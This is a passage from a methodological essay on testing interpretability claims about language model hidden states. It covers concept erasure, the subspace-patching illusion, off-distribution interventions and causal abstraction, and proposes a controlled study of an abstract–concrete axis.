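| Class-mean directions | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

The original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses those two. The precise methods did more damage than random removal for all three, but their effects were much smaller. For grammatical role, accuracy fell by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used the original method.

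Removing random directions is still a fairly weak control, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the states vary along them. Class-mean directions often have high variance, so removing them could do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would remove unrelated directions with the same variance.

A second control gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered to 97% after either precise method, but only to 87% after the original method.

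The model may still use the information carried by a direction even if removing that direction has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so another can take over when one fails.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers can also train a direction to have the effect they want. In distributed alignment search, they run the model on two inputs, A and B, and copy only the position along a direction v from one state to the other:

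h′ = h_B + [v·(h_A − h_B)] v

They then adjust v until the model's output for B changes as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this procedure can find a direction that produces the intended change even though the model does not normally use it.

Their example is a tiny network that turns a number x into three values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is always x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

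Copying the position along (1, 1, 0) from the input 5 to the input 1 changes the three values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention used the variation in the first value to switch on the second, which the network otherwise never uses, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. They trained directions to make the model prefer "John" by copying information about the order of the names from another sentence. In the table, 0% means no change in the model's preference for the right name, and 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

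| What they copied | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that the next step reads | 14% | 128% |

Copying everything inside the MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying only one learned direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

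The hidden state after layer 8 gave much more consistent results. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything passed on at that token goes through it. This is reassuring for centroid analysis, which normally uses residual stream states.

### Replies to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the effect is a property of distributed representations, not an illusion. They apply the test to the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries x. After they remove the part of that direction that the output does not depend on, only 20% of the direction's effect remains, so the test seems to reject a correct explanation.

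However, this calculation uses the shortened vector left after the removal. Scaling that vector back to length 1, as in the original experiments, restores the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the toy network has one output, which depends on only one direction. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in larger networks.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The direction inside GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, compared with 75% for the direction in the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so moving the preference almost halfway is a substantial effect for one component. Their experiment on factual recall trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only have learned to produce one particular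 answer.

The effect of copying the MLP direction is a poor guide to what the MLP contributes, since copying the whole MLP did not weaken the right answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, which in GPT-2's MLP would have to be about −55%.

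Training often selects such parts because it rewards larger effects. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a learned direction in the last hidden state moved the model's judgement of film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from the largest possible effect to the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned directions' effects close to that target.

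The excess also occurs in the residual stream in earlier layers, so using hidden states does not fully solve the problem. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole state, at 141% against 124%. Class-mean directions avoid this bias because researchers compute them without looking at the output, but choosing the layer and size that work best can reintroduce some of it.

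### States outside the normal range

A class-mean move can also produce a state that no real text would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two states per group:

| Group | State 1 | State 2 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

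Their network outputs "A" if any of three units is active. One unit adds the first two numbers in the state and subtracts the last two. It is active only if the result is positive, which never happens for the four real states. Moving the first B state by the difference between the centroids gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). For this state the result is 0.5, so only this unit switches on and the network outputs "A".

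The move therefore succeeds through a route that real A states never use. Moving the second B state also changes the output to "A", but through a unit that is active for one of the real A states. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which route produced it.

Checking the distance to the target centroid would not expose the problem either, because the moved state is 0.5 from A's centroid, closer than the real A states, which are 0.71 away. Comparing the moved state with the group's variation in each direction would expose it, because the moved state's fourth number is −0.5 and both real A states have 0. The same check would be useful for Rana's moves, which also leave each state as far from its new centroid as it was from the old one.

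Grant and colleagues found that class-mean moves, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all shift language model states outside their usual distribution. This can be harmless if the shift is in directions that do not affect later layers, but it can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of their example, a moved state gives "A" in one context and, in another, a third answer which that context would not normally produce.

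### Flexible maps and random networks

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious use of interventions. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network's hidden states, and swap those parts between runs on different inputs. If the network's answers change as the algorithm's would, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Distributed alignment search usually does the matching with a linear map, a rotation of the hidden-state space.

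Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. They mainly assume that different inputs produce different states and that each output can be produced by some state at every layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then rearrange the states so that every swap gives the required answer, and researchers attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

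They also tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible nonlinear maps, even networks with random weights matched the algorithm on essentially 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress during training.

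This result shows that a successful intervention is not necessarily evidence of a learned mechanism, though it does not undermine a simple centroid move, which has no flexible map to train. Linear interventions can also succeed without a learned mechanism, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction inside an MLP with random weights. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, so it cannot by itself prove that assumption.

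### Why a successful push does not identify the axis

A successful move shows that adding a direction is sufficient to change the output under the conditions tested. It does not show that the direction is the only one that works, or the one the model normally uses. Suppose later layers respond only to a state's position along some direction r. Adding a vector at an angle θ to r has an effect proportional to the vector's length times cos θ. A vector at 70° to r therefore has the same effect as one along r if it is 2.9 times as long, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of such vectors. In ConfabQA, for instance, Kazei found three directions, 50° to 81° apart, that each turned most of Qwen's confabulations into the opening of a refusal.

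A researcher can narrow down the possibilities by copying a state's position along v from one real text to another, instead of adding a vector of any length, and comparing the effect with that of copying the whole state. If copying the whole state makes the model write about tools but copying the position along v does nothing, the model probably doesn't normally use v to make that distinction at that layer, even if a large enough push along v works. If the two effects are similar, the model may normally use v, but the match might also come from other parts of the state cancelling each other out. Copying everything except the position along v would help to check this, because it should have little effect if the model mainly uses v.

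## What a study should show before claiming an internal axis

Each of the four claims about hidden states needs its own comparison. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each.

| Claim | Comparison | What counts as passing | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Held-out words or sentences, with real and with shuffled labels | Higher accuracy than at least 95% of shuffles | Whether length, topic or wording explains the result |
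| Organised | Rival axes tested in the same way, and new wordings and topics | More variance explained than by the rivals, and similar accuracy in the new texts | Whether the word vectors already had this layout |
| Learned | Text-only baselines, static embeddings and randomised networks | A margin over the strongest of them that is clearly above zero | Whether the output depends on the structure |
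| Used | Moves along the axis and equally large moves in other directions | The predicted change in output, larger than from almost all the other moves | Whether the model normally uses this direction, and what it stands for |

The wording of a claim should match the comparison behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the states changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that they have found "the" refusal mechanism.

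In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that just over half had wording that could imply more than the method had shown. This figure is rough because a language model coded the claims and treated "encodes" and "represents" as the strongest kind, although many researchers use these words loosely. A second run of the same model with a fixed prompt gave 42%.

A weak baseline can produce the margin that the third claim requires. Braun simulated hidden states for two groups that differed only in surface features, and compared a probe trained on the states with a classifier trained on the surface features. When the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200, the classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, because it had to fit more weights to the same few hundred items. The share of simulations with a falsely significant margin rose from 3% to 99%. Researchers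 should therefore try baselines of several sizes and report the margin over the most accurate one.

A study also needs to account for uncertainty in the baseline. In one of Braun's tests for leaked benchmark questions, doing so raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### A published abstract–concrete axis

In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) looked for an abstract–concrete axis in four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They used more than 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with nouns that people had rated as highly concrete, and a similar number with highly abstract nouns. They asked each model to rate the noun's concreteness from 1 to 5 and recorded the hidden state at the end of this prompt. They computed the class-mean direction in every layer and combined the directions from all layers into one per model.

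The test used 500 pairs of sentences, with the same noun used literally in one and figuratively in the other, such as a broken window and a window into a company's plans. From the middle layers onwards, the direction separated the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.90.

The noun's identity cannot explain this result, because both sentences contain the same noun. But the literal examples mention storms and gates while the figurative ones mention policies and salaries, so averaged static word vectors might also separate many of the pairs. The hidden state may also partly reflect the rating the model was about to give, because the prompt asked about concreteness.

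Ghosh and Jiang then shifted the models' hidden states along the direction while the models rewrote sentences. Human judges found that 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences became literal with a shift towards the concrete side, compared with 39 to 52 without a shift. With a shift towards the abstract side, 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences became figurative, while none did without a shift.

Ghosh and Jiang did not compare their direction with random directions of the same length. Pushing the hidden states in a random direction might also make the model drop a metaphor or produce an odd phrase that judges read as figurative. They acknowledge that their direction may include other properties that go along with concreteness.

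### Choosing words and sentences

The following design for a small model would fill these gaps. It tests whether the model organises nouns by concreteness, whether its layers add anything beyond the word vectors, and whether its output depends on the resulting organisation.

The study needs about 400 nouns, half abstract and half concrete. The public concreteness ratings that Ghosh and Jiang used cover about 19,000 nouns, but Flor (2024) warns in *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors* that many published ratings are unreliable because the raters disagreed. The researcher should therefore choose nouns with extreme average ratings and little disagreement.

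The nouns come from eight topics, such as law, science, music and sport, with 25 abstract and 25 concrete nouns in each. Within a topic, the researcher pairs each abstract noun with a concrete one that has a similar length and frequency and the same number of tokens. The two lists should also have similar word endings. For example, the abstract list could include "nation" and the concrete list "station". A classifier given only these surface properties should then score about 50%.

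Every noun appears in the same eight templates, such as "The answer to the clue was ___", for a total of 3,200 sentences. The researcher uses four topics and four templates to choose the layer and compute the centroids. The researcher then writes down the layer, the direction and all predictions before testing the 200 nouns from the other topics in the other templates.

Each test noun counts once, with its states averaged over the four templates. If the rule gets 80% of the nouns right, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for a test on 20 nouns. For more complicated measures, the researcher can get an interval by resampling nouns, keeping each noun's sentences together.

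The rival axes could be living against non-living, pleasant against unpleasant, and common against rare. Each needs its own 400 nouns, matched on everything except the property being tested. The contrasts also need to be equally extreme. If one axis compared words like "granite" and "justice" while another compared only mildly pleasant and mildly unpleasant words, the test would unfairly favour concreteness.

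The researcher should repeat the analysis in several small models, such as GPT-2 Small, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-160M, and in copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the evidence that different models converge on the same internal representations is fragile, so an axis found in one model may not exist in another.

### Words with two senses

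These word lists can test the first two claims but can barely test the third, because static embeddings do too well on them. *On the Geometry of Concreteness* (Wartena, 2022) found a clear concreteness direction in static embeddings for English and German, and several methods gave roughly the same direction. Bochkarev, Khristoforov and colleagues predicted human concreteness ratings from word co-occurrence and static embeddings with a rank correlation of up to 0.906. If static vectors classify 95% of the test nouns correctly, a language model can beat them by at most 5 percentage points.

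The third claim therefore needs nouns whose sense depends on context, as in these four sentences:

- At the election, he lost his seat.
- On the train, he lost his seat.
- At the election, he lost his umbrella.
- On the train, he lost his umbrella.

The context comes first because these models cannot look ahead. A seat in parliament is more abstract than a seat on a train, so the state at "seat" should be further towards the abstract side in the first sentence than in the second. But attention might carry something abstract from "election" to any noun that follows, and the umbrella sentences control for this. If a(x, y) is the position of noun y after opening x along the axis fixed earlier, with higher values for more abstract, the prediction is that this quantity is positive:

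[a(election, seat) − a(train, seat)] − [a(election, umbrella) − a(train, umbrella)]

For averaged static vectors, the difference between the two brackets is exactly zero, because the two openings have the same number of words and changing one to the other shifts the average by the same amount in both brackets. Ben-Ami and colleagues used the same kind of cancellation with two questions and two clips from the same video. They got 0.43 on the probe's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.48.

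A network with random layers can give a nonzero value, because attention does more than add up word vectors. The researcher should therefore run the whole analysis on 99 networks with trained word vectors and random layers, recomputing the centroids in each.

With 100 two-sense nouns, a control noun for each and four pairs of openings, this part takes 1,600 sentences. If the axis did not respond to the noun's sense, 59 or more of the 100 nouns would have a positive average about 4% of the time.

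### An intervention with a stated prediction

Testing the fourth claim requires an output that concreteness should affect. For example, the researcher could take the model's next-word probabilities after "The station was" and add them up separately for 30 physical adjectives, such as "wet" and "wooden", and 30 equally common other adjectives, such as "unfair" and "legal". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals. A model that does not already favour physical adjectives after concrete nouns is too weak for this test. This may well be true of the smallest models.

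Moving the noun's state towards the concrete centroid should raise the score, moving it towards the abstract centroid should lower it, and larger moves should have larger effects. For comparison, the researcher makes 99 moves of the same length, each along the difference between the average states of two random halves of the nouns used to build the axis. The researcher also moves the state along the rival axes to test whether the effect is specific to concreteness. The model's output should remain grammatical after the move.

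To check whether the model normally uses the axis, the researcher can again copy states between real texts. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, judges steering by how closely it reproduces the effect of a real change in the input. The researcher could copy the whole state at "seat" from "On the train, his seat was" into "At the election, his seat was", then repeat the test, copying only the state's position along the axis. If copying the whole state shifts the score by 1.0 and copying only the position shifts it by 0.05, the model mostly relies on something other than the axis.

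An intervention can give a clear result, as Ben-Ami and colleagues show with a video model that could reply that it had not yet seen enough evidence. Adding a combination of their "seen enough" directions turned this reply into an answer in 101 cases, compared with 3 for an equally large change aimed at the wrong target. In a second model, the numbers were 91 and 7. The effect in the first model was larger than that of any of the 35 alternative directions (p = 1/36). However, subtracting the directions had no more effect than a control of the same size, so Ben-Ami and colleagues claim only that adding them is sufficient.

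Passing all of these tests would still not establish what the direction means. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, can matter for behaviour and contain decodable information without having the role researchers assign to it.

### Results that would refute the claim

Each of these results would refute part of the claim:

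- **No transfer.** Accuracy is high for the first four topics and templates but close to 50% for the new ones. The direction then reflects particular topics or wordings.
- **A stronger rival.** Another axis explains as much of the variance. Concreteness may still be decodable, but it is not the main way the model organises these nouns.
- **No effect of sense.** Changing the opening moves "umbrella" as far as "seat", or random layers give an equally large difference. The trained layers then do not adjust the noun's position on this axis to its sense.
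- **No specific effect on output.** Moves along the axis change the adjectives no more than the control moves do. The model then does not use this direction at that layer and position.

The sense test is the most likely to overturn a claim based on a tidy plot, because static vectors alone could pass the first two tests.

A nonsignificant result does not refute anything by itself. If the 95% interval for a margin runs from −2 to +12 points, the data fit both no effect and a large one. An interval from −2 to +2 would rule out a large effect.

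### The Dead Salmons recommendations and their cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting rules that apply to any method for explaining a model. Researchers should state:

- which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the fit
- how much error the best explanation leaves
- whether other explanations fit equally well, in which case they should report the whole set
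- how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis choices
- which null models they tested against
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain

The paper also includes an optional formal notation for these choices, but researchers are meant to take its rules on null models, uncertainty and scope literally. For an axis, the rule on scope would mean reporting how far the direction can rotate before accuracy drops.

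*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the concern about compute by pointing out that these checks require no retraining. Label shuffling and resampling reuse saved hidden states, and other null models need at most one new run each. Twenty random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

This reply is mostly convincing, but it slightly understates how much computation the checks take for centroid analysis. Random rotations, one of the suggested null models, cannot affect centroid results. Random layers are more informative, but each draw requires a new run over all the sentences. With only 20 draws, a single random network that matches the trained model makes the result non-significant. Running 99 draws is practical for a small model but may not be for one with 70 billion parameters.

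Label shuffles take very little compute, even for trained probes. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. With 1,000 items per group and 2,048 dimensions, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

### Objections

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from this burden. The exemption is sensible as long as the researcher presents the axis as a hypothesis and tests it on new data, as in the posts on GPT-2 and Gemma. It is harder to justify when a researcher claims in a post's title that a model "organises meaning" along an axis, because readers will take that as a finding.

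Another criticism is that these baselines are too weak a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting for such artefacts "a low bar", because a result that beats random networks can still have several incompatible explanations. In its example, a small network copies a binary input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is active. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so an explanation that mentions only one fits as well as one that mentions both. Switching on each unit separately while the input is 0 shows that both can affect the output.

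The same problem applies to word properties. Concrete nouns are also easier to picture, and children tend to learn them earlier. An axis for any of these properties would outperform shuffled labels and random networks about equally well. Separating the properties requires words that rank high on one and low on another, and there may be too few of these for a good test. This is probably the most serious limit on the design above, and adding more null models would not fix it.

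Others argue that usefulness matters more than finding a true axis. In one version of this view, Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by progress on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would fail there, and that probes and steering vectors often do worse on new kinds of text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

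The pragmatic view is right for claims that are only about usefulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ghosh and Jiang's direction identified figurative idioms in one dataset with an AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 98.5% for a classifier trained on that dataset. Someone who needs to find idioms can use the direction without knowing whether it represents concreteness. On one dataset of metonymy, where a word stands for something related to it (as when "the church" means its members), the direction scored only 60.2% and the trained classifier 62.6%. Users therefore need to test the direction on their own kind of text and check whether a simple word classifier does as well.

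Fixed thresholds can also be criticised as arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which calls for shared guidelines, answers this objection for steering by arguing that guidelines can require realistic tests without setting exact thresholds. That seems right for interventions, because an effect that is large in one task may be trivial in another. The 95% level for shuffled labels is also only a convention, but it makes studies easier to compare.

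### What an exploratory post can afford

Several checks are easy enough to include in any post about a small model. The researcher can use the same templates for both groups, hold out whole words, shuffle the labels 999 times and run averaged static vectors on the same texts. Testing one rival axis with the same number of words adds little effort. Reporting every layer and axis examined, the number of words, and how the groups differ in word length and token count takes almost no extra work. Together, these steps would probably take a day or two, mostly spent choosing words.

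A study needs the two-sense sentences and the random-layer networks only if it claims that the model's layers add something. These take more work, mainly because someone has to write and check the sentences. Interventions are necessary only if the study claims that the model uses the axis, and several models and seeds only if it makes claims about language models in general.

A post without these stronger tests can still report a useful result if it keeps the claim narrow. It might state that a centroid rule classified 31 of 40 new nouns correctly using hidden states from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and 30 using static vectors.
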